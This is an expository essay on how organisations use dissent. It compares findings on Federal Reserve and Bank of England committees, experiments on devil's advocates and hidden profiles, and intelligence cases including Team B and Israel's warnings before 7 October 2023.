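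Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2025), in *Policy by Committee*, studied 365 of its meetings between 1976 and 2019. They used an AI model to identify each member's arguments and checked samples of its work against human readings. They found that disagreement came mostly from members drawing different conclusions about the same topics. Of the arguments that cited data, 82% relied on information available to everyone, such as government statistics.

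They did so because they had different beliefs about how the economy works. Some thought low unemployment pushes prices up strongly, while others thought the effect was weak. The first group predicted more inflation than their colleagues when workers were scarce and less when many people were out of work, as their theory implies. If the difference were only one of temperament, they would have predicted more inflation in both cases. These differences lasted for years, even though the members heard one another's views at every meeting.

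This qualifies the earlier advice that reviewers should draw on different evidence. People with the same evidence can still make different mistakes if they interpret it differently. A laboratory director could therefore choose reviewers who disagree about how accidents happen, as well as reviewers who inspect different equipment.

Laarits and colleagues also found that the committee's decisions tended to be closer to the wishes of members whose recent forecasts had been more accurate. These members were also less likely to vote against the decision. When a member's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the chance of dissent was 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points lower, compared with an average chance of 6.9%. Members' individual forecasts are available only from 1992, but a rougher measure based on what members said in meetings gives similar results back to 1976.

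However, members with similarly good forecasting records can still disagree about what to do. When the committee cut interest rates in July 2019, Esther George, president of the Kansas City bank, dissented, although she had forecast about as well as two colleagues who supported the cut. The recent past fitted both her view that inflation no longer responded much to unemployment and their view that low inflation showed interest rates had been too high.

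### When recent success is a poor guide

Rewarding committee members for accuracy can mean rewarding luck. Laarits and colleagues use a mathematical model to show when a committee would give recent results too much weight. In the model, two members hold different theories, both partly wrong, and the best policy is based on a mixture of the two. Let *w** be the ideal weight on the first member's theory. If both members cared only about fitting the latest data, the actual weight would average *w** but fluctuate with the data. If both refused to change their positions, the weight would stay at one half, which is usually wrong. The committee's expected loss is roughly proportional to the weight's squared bias plus its variance.

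Suppose that the ideal weight, *w**, is 0.6 and that following the data makes the weight vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. Following the data completely gives an error of 0.2² = 0.04, while ignoring the data gives (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01. The error is smallest, at 0.008, when the members move only a fifth of the way from equal weights towards the weight the data suggest. More generally, some stubbornness helps whenever the variance from following the data exceeds (½ − *w**)². The members should be more willing to give way when the data are more informative.

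The model also shows that a committee can beat its best member only if each member's theory explains something that the other's does not, the members are willing to listen, and the data are good enough to distinguish between the theories. Laarits and colleagues did not measure whether the Federal Reserve had overreacted to noise, so that part of their argument is theoretical.

It nevertheless matters most for catastrophic risk, because data about rare disasters are so poor. Suppose a body has made 60 dangerous decisions without a disaster. One member believes each decision carried a 1% chance of disaster, and another believes 0.1%. The probability of a clean record is 55% on the pessimist's estimate and 94% on the optimist's, so the record favours the optimist by only 1.7 to 1. Yet their colleagues will remember that the pessimist gave 60 warnings and nothing happened. If they give influence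 to whoever has been right lately, the pessimist may have almost none left by the time a warning is correct.

### The chair's influence and the price of dissent

*Policy by Committee* describes a committee that weighs its members' views by their record, while *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, a study of an earlier period, describes one that mostly follows its chair. For the latter, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) read the transcripts of 268 Federal Reserve meetings from 1966 to 1990 and recorded the interest rate that each participant wanted. They then estimated how much each member's preference affected the decision. If the chair wanted rates one percentage point higher, the committee's decision tended to be more than 0.8 points higher. The effect was about half as large for other governors and smaller still for regional presidents.

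The estimate probably overstates the chair's personal power. A skilled chair finds out what colleagues will accept and then proposes it, so the chair's stated preference may already reflect theirs. But a chair also has control that vote counts do not show, because members cannot vote against a proposal that is never put to them. In October 2026, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026), the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, announced strategy meetings at which the committee would make no policy decisions.

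Formal dissent was much rarer than disagreement. On average, about 18% of participants wanted a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the one the committee chose. But a member whose preferred rate was a full percentage point from the decision was only about six percentage points more likely to dissent than one who agreed with it. Who chaired the committee mattered more. Members were about 12 percentage points more likely to dissent under William Miller, who served briefly in the late 1970s, than under William McChesney Martin in the 1960s.

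Members also seemed to lose influence after dissenting. For each time a member had dissented in the previous four meetings, the pass-through from that member's preferences to the decision was almost 20% lower. Howes and colleagues favour the explanation that the chair punishes dissenters by ignoring them, but they acknowledge that members may instead dissent when they can see that the committee is moving away from them and that they will keep losing.

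Laarits and colleagues found that members whose forecasts have gone wrong dissent more and have less influence, and that the loss of influence lasts into the next quarter. Bad forecasts could therefore be a further explanation, causing both the dissent and the later loss of influence without any punishment for dissenting. Howes and colleagues could not check this because individual forecasts do not exist for their period.

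### Can both findings be true?

The findings about accuracy and about the chair conflict less than they appear to. Laarits and colleagues compare members with one another at the same meeting, and their result holds when they leave out the chair. An accurate member could have more influence than an inaccurate one while both have much less than the chair. Accurate members might also gain influence through the chair, if the chair listens to whoever has been right and steers the committee that way.

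The two studies also measure different things. *Policy by Committee* compares members' wishes with the committee's decision, but a member whose wishes match the decision may have shaped it or may simply agree with a chair who reads the data the same way. The paper's separate measure of influence, which credits members for proposing or defending a decision in the meeting, gives weaker results in the same direction. The two studies' best data come from different decades, and the committee may have changed in between, especially after it began to publish its transcripts.

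If both accounts are roughly right, appointing people with different views is not enough. The chair also has to take those views seriously, and can most easily ignore the member who has had the least success recently. Having the chair speak last, as the groupthink experiments suggest, or requiring a written answer to each dissent might help, though neither study tests these remedies.

### Outside members at the Bank of England

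The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, founded in 1997, was designed to limit its chair's power. Its nine members vote individually, and each answers publicly for their own vote. Blinder and Morgan call the committee "individualistic" and note that Mervyn King, as governor, let his colleagues outvote him, partly to show that they could. Blinder and Morgan place the Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan at the other extreme, because he came close to dictating decisions as chair.

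The committee also has a kind of built-in disagreement that the Federal Reserve lacks. Five members hold senior posts at the Bank, and the finance minister appoints four outsiders, often academic economists, for fixed terms. Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in *Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC* (2009) that these outsiders dissented more often than insiders and usually wanted lower rates.

More dissent does not necessarily mean better judgement. Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or Private Assessments on a Monetary Policy Committee?*, used the voting records to separate what members wanted from how well they read the economy. They estimated that insiders made more precise assessments than outsiders, which is plausible because insiders work on the subject full time with a large staff. Outsiders can still be useful, because a less accurate member can catch errors that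 the others share, but the finding is a reason to give outsiders their own research staff.

The number of seats also matters. With five insiders and four outsiders, the outsiders can change the result only when at least one insider votes with them. A body that wants its outside members to be able to block a decision, rather than just argue against it, must give them a majority or require some of their votes. The Bank's arrangement is a reasonable compromise for interest rates, where a persuasive minority can win the next month's vote, but an irreversible decision may leave no chance to vote again.

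### Publishing votes and transcripts

Members may behave differently when the public can see what they say. The Federal Reserve provided an unusually good test of this. Until 1993, most members of its committee did not know that staff were keeping word-for-word transcripts of their meetings. The committee then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

Publication could make members prepare more carefully, or it could make them afraid to say anything that might look foolish. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software that identifies topics in text to compare the meetings before and after the change. They expected newer members to react more strongly than veterans because they had more of a reputation to build. They found signs of both effects. Newer members brought more facts and figures to the discussion of the economy, but they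 engaged less freely with their colleagues. Based on a measure of how far members influenced later discussion, the benefit appeared to outweigh the harm.

Other researchers emphasize the harm more. Howes and colleagues end their study in 1990 because they believe publication made members less likely to dissent or voice controversial opinions. Laarits and colleagues add a theoretical reason for caution. In their model, a small penalty for dissent can help by discouraging members from clinging to their own theories. If the penalty exceeds a certain level, several outcomes become stable, and the committee may settle on a poor theory because each member expects the others to support it.

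A published vote lets outsiders see which members objected and hold them responsible for objecting. A published transcript also exposes members' half-formed questions, which often lead to useful objections. A body worried about catastrophe could publish votes and written reasons promptly and keep its discussions private for some years, although no experiment has compared this arrangement with the alternatives.

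Central bankers have a special reason to worry about public disagreement. Interest rates affect the economy partly through what people expect the central bank to do next, so contradictory speeches may make policy less effective. Blinder has written of a "cacophony of voices", and the economist Annette Vissing-Jorgensen has argued that members compete to influence the markets' expectations. Laarits and colleagues suggest that investors may struggle to predict a committee whose members keep gaining and losing influence, and they find that the decisions they rated as tighter came with larger upward surprises in financial markets. That does not show that dissent caused the surprises or worsened inflation or unemployment. Investors may also learn from an honest split that a change is likely. The problem would be smaller for a laboratory, whose decisions take effect whether or not anyone outside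 expected them.

### Did too little dissent worsen the inflation of 2021?

US inflation reached 7.0% in December 2021, yet the Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate close to zero until March 2022. No member of its rate-setting committee voted against a decision in 2021. Some critics concluded that groupthink had delayed the response.

The unanimous votes are poor evidence that members agreed. In September 2021, half of the 18 officials who submitted forecasts expected to raise rates in 2022, but everyone with a vote supported that month's decision. This fits the earlier pattern, in which members often disagreed but rarely cast a dissenting vote. The Federal Reserve has not yet released the transcripts for 2021, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the worried members pressed their case.

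The Bank of England allows a rough comparison, because its members did dissent. In November 2021 two of the nine, one insider and one outsider, voted to raise rates. In December the committee raised them by an eight-to-one vote, three months before the Federal Reserve moved. British inflation still peaked higher, at 11.1% compared with 9.1% in the United States. Open dissent and a slightly earlier start were not enough to prevent high inflation, but this doesn't show that dissent was useless, because Britain suffered more from the jump in gas prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the Bank for a lack of intellectual diversity, despite its outside members and split votes.

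It seems at least as likely that the committee was slow to respond in 2021 because members who feared inflation had lost influence. They had usually been wrong over the previous decade, and at the July 2019 meeting John Williams, president of the New York Fed, told his colleagues that they had kept "overpredicting inflation" and should learn from it. Influence may then have shifted towards members whose theories fitted those years. A few more dissenting votes would have changed little, since dissenters in the earlier records did not pull later decisions their way. This explanation is speculative because the study by Laarits and colleagues stops in 2019, but the claim that dissent would have produced a faster response is no better supported.

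### Split votes in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve has since had plenty of dissent. Its committee split nine to three in December 2025, eight to four in April 2026 and nine to three again in July. In October it voted ten to two to keep its main rate between 3.75% and 4%, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*. None of these splits prevented a decision, because seven of the 12 votes are enough. If no proposal won a majority, the existing rate would continue, which is a tolerable default, so the committee is protected from deadlock however badly its members disagree.

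The number of dissents is a crude measure of disagreement, because dissenters may want opposite things. In December 2025 the committee cut rates by a quarter of a point. One of the three dissenters, Stephen Miran, wanted a larger cut, while the other two wanted none. Someone who saw only the number of dissents might think a quarter of the committee wanted the same alternative. If the three had kept their objections to themselves, the count would have shown no disagreement.

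Some dissents concern wording rather than action. In August 2011 the committee kept rates near zero and said it expected to keep them there until at least mid-2013. Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis bank, supported the rate but opposed the announcement. His objection was serious because the announcement affected what investors expected over the next two years. But someone who saw only his vote could easily have concluded that he wanted a higher rate that day.

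Politics also makes dissents harder to interpret. When Miran dissented as a governor in 2025, he was on leave from his job as the president's chief economic adviser, and the president was publicly demanding lower rates. In October 2026, six days before the midterm elections, governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland bank, dissented in favor of raising rates. President Trump was trying to dismiss Cook at the time, as Irwin (2026) noted in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*. A vote alone cannot establish either governor's motive. Hammack's support for a rise is some evidence that Cook's case had merit apart from politics, since the president does not choose the heads of the regional banks. If a committee asks dissenters for written reasons, readers can at least judge their arguments.

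A split vote can also be stronger evidence than it looks. If 12 reviewers like those in the virus laboratory judged independently, each refusal would cancel one approval, so eight approvals and four refusals would provide the same evidence of safety as four approvals and no refusals. If their errors were correlated, the evidence would be weaker. The four who refused might also know something the other eight don't, so a laboratory would have to ask them before resuming dangerous work.

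## Appointing people to challenge the prevailing view in intelligence

Unlike members of a monetary policy committee, intelligence analysts usually cannot vote against a decision they think is wrong. They write a judgement and leave the decision to generals and ministers. Several agencies have therefore tried appointing a devil's advocate. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began assigning an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood.

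In psychologists' experiments, authentic dissent, meaning an objection from someone who believes it, has generally worked better than this kind of assigned opposition, though assigned opposition is probably better than none. The agencies' own history also shows that leaders can listen to a challenge and carry on as before.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

In early experiments on devil's advocates, participants typically read an expert's recommendation and then made a forecast or chose a plan. Some also read a devil's advocate's critique of the recommendation. Others read a complete counter-proposal as well, a method called dialectical inquiry. Charles Schwenk pooled these experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), its main result was that people who read a devil's advocate's critique made better judgements than people who did not.

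Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies of the two methods and found that experiments, mostly on students, favoured the devil's advocate, while case studies of real organisations favoured dialectical inquiry. Leaders took part only in the case studies. This may explain part of the difference, since a chief executive who commissions a counter-proposal presumably wants to read it.

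The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that acting out disagreement could replace real disagreement. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed an injury claim by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation bands, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant started below $150,000. The experimenters had written in advance the messages that each participant received from the other three.

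Two of these simulated colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award as her own opinion, or made the same arguments after the experimenter asked her to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced authentic dissent produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the view they already held.

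Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a better devil's advocate could be as effective as an ordinary dissenter. An accomplice typed the same script in every version of an eight-round discussion of a management problem. In one version she was an ordinary dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of her argument, or known to match it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the ordinary dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed her own argument.

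People may discount a devil's advocate partly because he would have objected anyway. When an ordinary reviewer in the virus laboratory refuses a request, the odds that it is safe fall to a quarter of what they were. A devil's advocate objects to every request, so his objection alone leaves the odds unchanged, and his colleagues can learn only from his arguments. This can't be the whole explanation, because some participants knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing and the benefit still disappeared. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part, since they cannot hope to change her mind.

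The result implies that managers should not thank people for playing devil's advocate when their objections are sincere. If the laboratory's safety engineer believes the filters are leaking, that label may lead her colleagues to treat her warning as an exercise.

### When each member holds different facts

Nemeth's experiments measured participants' thoughts and proposals on two problems, neither of which had a right answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave groups of three students a problem that had one. Each group had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each described by ten facts. Candidate C was clearly the best, but the researchers divided the facts among the students so that C looked mediocre to each of them alone.

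| Candidate | Good points (all facts) | Bad points (all facts) | Good points each member saw | Bad points each member saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B or D | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Each group member knew all of C's faults but only some of C's strengths, and all of the other candidates' strengths but only some of their faults. The group could identify C as the best candidate only by combining what its members knew, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile.

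The students studied their facts, wrote down their preferred candidate and handed back the sheets. The researchers then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed. They told every group that its members held different information, that one candidate was clearly the best, and that the decision had to be unanimous.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Groups that chose C |
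|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Preferred different wrong candidates | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred C | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Nobody in the second row's groups started with the right answer, but disagreement still helped, apparently because it made people talk more. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts. Groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One of the groups that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members compared preferences, found that they matched, and stopped. A body with weeks to decide could easily spare another 11 minutes to improve its decision.

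A single dissenter helped about as much as complete disagreement. Groups that split two to one chose C 44% of the time, and groups in which all three members disagreed chose it 43% of the time. This helps when choosing members, because it is easier to find one person with a different view than a group whose members all disagree.

The experiment doesn't justify much confidence in disagreement alone. Nearly three-quarters of the groups in the second row still chose the wrong pilot, and their advantage over the groups that agreed was barely statistically significant. Having a member who already favoured the right answer helped much more than having members disagree about wrong ones. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who invented the hidden profile, found no advantage from disagreement in 1985. Their divided groups succeeded 12% of the time and their united groups 24%, although they had less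 control over which option each member preferred.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) had earlier compared assigned and authentic disagreement, using 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies instead of students. In some of the three-person groups, all members preferred the same option, while in others they were split two to one. The researchers told some groups of each kind to use a devil's advocate, then measured whether groups sought out information that supported their preferred option and neglected information against it. Mixing people with different opinions reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

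Assigned and authentic disagreement may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to keep investing in a losing option. They had participants write down how they would divide money between two alternatives, then used the answers to form groups whose members had similar or different preferences. Over a series of decisions, groups became less likely to invest in a losing option when their members had different preferences and one of them also acted as devil's advocate. Investing less isn't always better, since a losing option sometimes recovers.

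### Why the experiments disagree

Schwenk's review supports using devil's advocates and Nemeth's experiments count against it, but they used different comparisons. Schwenk's review compared a devil's advocate with no criticism, while Nemeth's experiments mainly compared one with a sincere dissenter who made the same arguments. A devil's advocate could easily be better than no criticism and worse than a sincere dissenter.

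The measures also differed. Forecasts can be checked for accuracy, but a longer list of solutions may just contain more bad ones. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise this problem about much of the research on dissent, noting that creative solutions are not necessarily better. They also point out that a devil's advocate procedure adds structure to a discussion, which may improve decisions even if the disagreement itself has no effect.

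Nemeth found that a devil's advocate makes people defend their original view, which is hard to reconcile with the older finding that people who hear from one judge better. A plausible explanation is that many participants in the older experiments were reading criticism of somebody else's recommendation, whereas Nemeth's participants had already committed to a low award and had their own position to defend. If this is right, an organisation should bring in its devil's advocate before anyone announces a preference. The researchers did not test the timing directly.

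The evidence favours finding someone who already disagrees, where possible, and giving that person a protected place in the procedure. The Catholic Church did something similar after it abolished the traditional role of devil's advocate in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard him out and decided that his argument was irrelevant. A body with no such critic should probably still appoint a devil's advocate, since a weak challenge does little harm when the decision can wait.

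### The American study of 1974

US intelligence officials argued over most of these points long before psychologists tested them. American agencies, like Israel's, failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Two days before it began, the American agencies judged a major outbreak of fighting unlikely in a joint warning report. William Colby had become director of central intelligence only a month before the war. He told Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, that analysts needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus.

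Colby's staff began with small trials. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, his deputy for coordinating the agencies, had an officer play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Staff then did the same with a paper about Soviet policy towards the West. Meanwhile Graham asked the Product Review Division, which checked the quality of finished intelligence, to study how to make such challenges a permanent practice.

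The division finished its study in November 1974, after interviewing the national intelligence officers who supervised major estimates, as well as current and former managers of the offices that produced intelligence. The options ranged from an occasional outside consultant, to a panel of three or four eminent experts, to a new office as large as the national intelligence officers' own organisation. The study concluded that managers were generally most willing to accept the options "least likely to have a real impact".

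The division asked people how they would like to be challenged, and they preferred to be challenged gently. Any group of executives would probably prefer the same, so their enthusiasm for an arrangement is not evidence that it will work.

Still, some of the managers' objections were good. Several said that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everyone, including the advocate, knows it is an act. Nemeth's experiments later gave some support to the complaint about artificiality. Others said that analysts should settle disagreements while drafting, instead of waiting for a separate office to attack the finished paper. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do, other than worry, with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct.

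Richard Shryock, who ran the Product Review Division, offered a partial answer. He thought the challenge was mainly meant to remind analysts of what they might have overlooked, and that policymakers did not need a second opinion on every paper. In his view, the challenger did not have to know more than the experts, but must not share their preconceptions or spend all day reading the same reports. This is close to the statistical argument for using reviewers with different sources of error.

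In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise. Most papers would go through the normal process, and national intelligence officers would be responsible for getting minority views heard. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only if a paper was unusually important, its judgements were controversial, or an error could do serious harm. That officer would follow the paper from start to finish and collect objections from other dissenters. If a mistake could be very damaging, the director would also get a written report.

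Limiting formal challenges to the most dangerous errors was sensible, for the same reason that the virus laboratory might require unanimity only for its riskiest requests. The weakness was that Wilson proposed to let George Carver, the head of the national intelligence officers, decide when his own officers' work needed a challenge and who would provide it. Carver had just attacked the whole idea in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". No record shows that Colby acted on the proposal.

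### Team B

The best-known American challenge, in 1976, had the opposite fault, because critics of the agencies' estimates helped choose the challengers. Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, believed that the estimates had understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. In 1975 they asked for a competing analysis. Colby put them off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Three panels of outside experts, together called Team B, examined the same data as the government's analysts, who became Team A. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another Soviet air defences, and the third Soviet objectives.

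The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) judged that the technical panels had been clearly constructive. Their members and the government's analysts listened to each other and made concessions. The third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was much less successful. Its members represented only one segment of expert opinion, and the committee concluded that this had predetermined the outcome. The panel also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although its job was to produce alternatives to the current one.

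The committee also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and for letting others cast them as "doves" although their analysts held a wide range of views. Someone then leaked garbled, one-sided details to the press, which turned an argument about evidence into a public fight.

Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, arguing that members of the advisory board cared more about changing the estimate's conclusions than about improving its quality. He noted that the agencies could already record dissents and often did. He also said that pitting them against a panel with known views had made analysts less willing to express balanced judgments. The rest of the committee still recommended outside reviews, provided that the reviewers represented a broad range of opinion and were supervised more closely.

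Like a devil's advocate, a challenge team with a fixed conclusion provides no evidence by reaching it. If the panel on objectives would have called the Soviet Union more dangerous than the agencies thought, regardless of the data, its conclusion was not evidence of greater danger, though its arguments could still have been good. But the panel was presented to the public as an independent second look, which made it more misleading than an open devil's advocate would have been.

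The committee chose not to judge whose estimates were right. Later evidence counted against the panel on objectives. In a 1993 article, Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official, compared the panel's claims with the record. The panel had suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no sign that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, yet suggested that the navy might have such a system in service anyway, treating the lack of evidence almost as a reason for alarm.

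An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies' own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also consistently exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. On that question, Team B was pushing the analysts further in the wrong direction. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet military doctrine, which is harder to check than a count of bombers.

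Even the technical panels succeeded mainly in their process. The missile panel argued that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies believed, but in the mid-1980s the CIA lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles. A courteous, well-informed challenge may therefore have made part of the estimate worse. This is one case, and the technical panels still look like the better model, but it shows why a body should not judge its challengers by how often it accepts their arguments.

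Together, Wilson's proposal and Team B suggest that neither the people being challenged nor their committed opponents should choose the challengers. A company board, for example, could ask someone with no stake in the project to choose them, and require that at least one challenger expect the executives to be right.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

After the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence service did what Colby had only proposed and set up a permanent unit to contest its own assessments. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the border defences around Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The unit's head had reportedly warned that a confrontation was coming.

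The evidence for this is a letter the officer wrote on 3 December 2023, eight weeks after the attack. The Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 obtained the letter, and The Times of Israel summarised the broadcast in *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The officer, whom neither outlet named, listed four warnings in the letter.

| Date in 2023 | Form | Audience |
|---|---|---|
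| 21 September | Written note | Decision-makers in the army and the government |
| 26 September | Written note | The same |
| 26 September | Speech | Military intelligence's annual strategic assessment meeting |
| 27 September | Weekly debate | The head of military intelligence |

In all four, the officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. Most Israeli officials, by contrast, believed that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet.

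The officer had an obvious interest in describing the warnings favourably after the disaster. But if the two notes went to as many people as the letter claims, a false account would have been easy to expose. Wagner (2024), in *Israel’s Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, gives a more general reason for caution. Much of what outsiders know comes from leaks to heavily censored media. Wagner thinks the leaked material is genuine, but that someone chose it to keep attention on the army's failures and away from the government's.

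Published accounts suggest several reasons why the warnings changed nothing. Israeli leaders already had a theory that explained Hamas's behaviour. Hamas had stayed largely out of recent fighting between Israel and another group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and seemed to care more about Gaza's economy. The theory was also convenient because, according to Wagner, the government wanted troops in the West Bank to protect settlers, and the army had moved three battalions there from the Gaza border some weeks before the attack. In the week before the attack, senior defence officials were still saying that Hamas was not preparing for war.

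The unit's argument was also too general to act on. As the letter describes it, the warning gave no date, place or method. A reader who fully accepted it might have prepared only for a few days of rocket fire. An army cannot stay on high alert for long just because a confrontation may come "soon", and the officer apparently had no power to make anyone choose a less demanding precaution.

Other people had the missing details. Women soldiers who watched the border on camera had reported Hamas training to attack tanks and fly paragliders. Intelligence officers also had a copy of Hamas's invasion plan, which they called "Jericho Wall". A sergeant in the signals intelligence unit 8200, known publicly as V, noticed that Hamas's exercises matched the plan. V told senior intelligence officers in an email, later quoted by the American defence research institute IDA, that it was "no longer a plan only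 on paper". According to the German broadcaster DW, the army later found in an investigation that Hamas had begun discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel.

V was an authentic dissenter with specific evidence, the kind of critic who did better in the experiments, but V had no more success than the devil's advocate. The army's Gaza division thought Hamas aspired to carry out the plan but lacked the ability. Wagner argues that senior officers discounted the soldiers on the border partly because of the soldiers' sex and rank. He also describes a new computer system that pooled intelligence for analysts to search. It replaced the practice of sending assessments directly to senior officers, so people had to know what to look for.

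The situation closely resembled a hidden profile. One officer had a reason to expect a confrontation, a sergeant had evidence of how Hamas would fight, and soldiers on the border could see the rehearsals. The students in the laboratory had the advantage of sitting at the same table and knowing that each of them held different facts. A challenge unit might do more good by finding and combining such scattered information than by arguing better against the consensus.

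A general reminder to doubt can achieve little, as the last few hours before the October 7 attack showed. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reconstructs those hours mainly from unnamed sources. At 3:20 a.m. an aide woke the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, because Hamas fighters had switched on Israeli SIM cards that Israel was secretly monitoring. The aide said all intelligence officials agreed that nothing unusual was about to happen. Halevi wrote himself a note: "Do not think this is nothing."

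Halevi then tried to imagine what Hamas might be planning. He thought of a landing by sea and a raid through a tunnel, but not a mass invasion. He ordered small reinforcements to guard against those two attacks, and some never arrived. Commanders also avoided visible preparations so that Hamas would not discover how Israel was watching it. Halevi was, in effect, acting as his own devil's advocate. In Ilnai's account, the others on his call were commanders and aides, and none of them had the job of presenting possibilities he had missed.

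The military has since investigated itself several times. *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* (Lappin, 2025) reported that a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman named six main causes of the disaster, headed by failures of intelligence and of basic assumptions. The intelligence directorate's own inquiries had found no negligence by any of its personnel. Ynet's opinion article *Examining the failures of Israel’s intelligence on October 7* took those inquiries as a sign that the directorate was still trapped in the same way of thinking.

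This episode alone does not show that the unit was useless, or that its superiors were foolish to discount its warning. A unit whose job is to contest the consensus will sometimes predict a war that happens. A fair judgment would also require knowing how often it predicted wars that did not happen, and the published accounts do not give that figure. Leaders who had heard many false warnings could reasonably have discounted another. Colleagues can likewise come to discount a Federal Reserve member who dissents too often.

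Wagner proposes requiring analysts who reject a warning to write down why, what would follow if they were wrong, and which new observations would support the minority view. In this case, that could have led someone to ask whether Hamas was rehearsing an attack, which the border soldiers could already have answered. An organisation could go further and require a written reply to the devil's advocate before a particular decision, such as moving three battalions away from Gaza. Israeli officers might still have given a bad reply, but they would have had to think about a specific risk.

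### Do these techniques improve accuracy?

American intelligence agencies took formal challenges more seriously after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, ordered the creation of a "red cell" to write unconventional papers meant to provoke thought rather than give an official judgement. The cell was already in place when the agencies wrongly concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 2005 a presidential commission on that failure called for more contrarian groups, which it said "must be licensed to be troublesome".

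Devil's advocacy and competing teams are now classed as structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures that make analysts spell out their reasoning, for example by listing their assumptions or comparing several explanations. Agencies have taught these techniques widely, mostly because they seem sensible. The RAND review *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that almost nobody had checked systematically whether they worked.

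RAND's researchers ran a small pilot study in which they interviewed analysts and read a sample of intelligence reports. Reports that used the techniques tended to cover a wider range of outcomes and consequences than the others, but the pilot did not establish whether they were more often correct. The difference may also have arisen because more careful analysts were more likely to use the techniques. The agencies did not pay for a larger study.

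Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of research on twelve core analytic techniques was fairly favorable to devil's advocacy, finding that conflict tended to improve analysis. Much of the relevant evidence comes from laboratory experiments like those Schwenk pooled, so it has the same limits. Intelligence analysts have largely stopped using devil's advocacy.

Welton Chang and colleagues are more sceptical. They argued in 2018 that many techniques try to correct a bias in one direction without checking whether they push analysts too far in the other. For example, a devil's advocate who reduces overconfidence may leave people too unsure to act on a good judgement. They also pointed out that techniques with many subjective steps can make analysts less consistent. Wagner, who teaches the techniques, is more positive because he has seen them make students question their intuitions and leave a record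 that others can check. His experience supports using them for training but is weak evidence that they improve accuracy.

In 2018, researchers directly tested a popular technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, which involves comparing each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. They gave intelligence analysts a problem for which the correct probabilities could be calculated. Analysts who had just learned the technique were slightly less accurate than those who used whatever method they liked. The technique is not a form of built-in disagreement, since one person can use it alone, but the result shows that a reasonable procedure agencies had taught for years could fail its first careful test.

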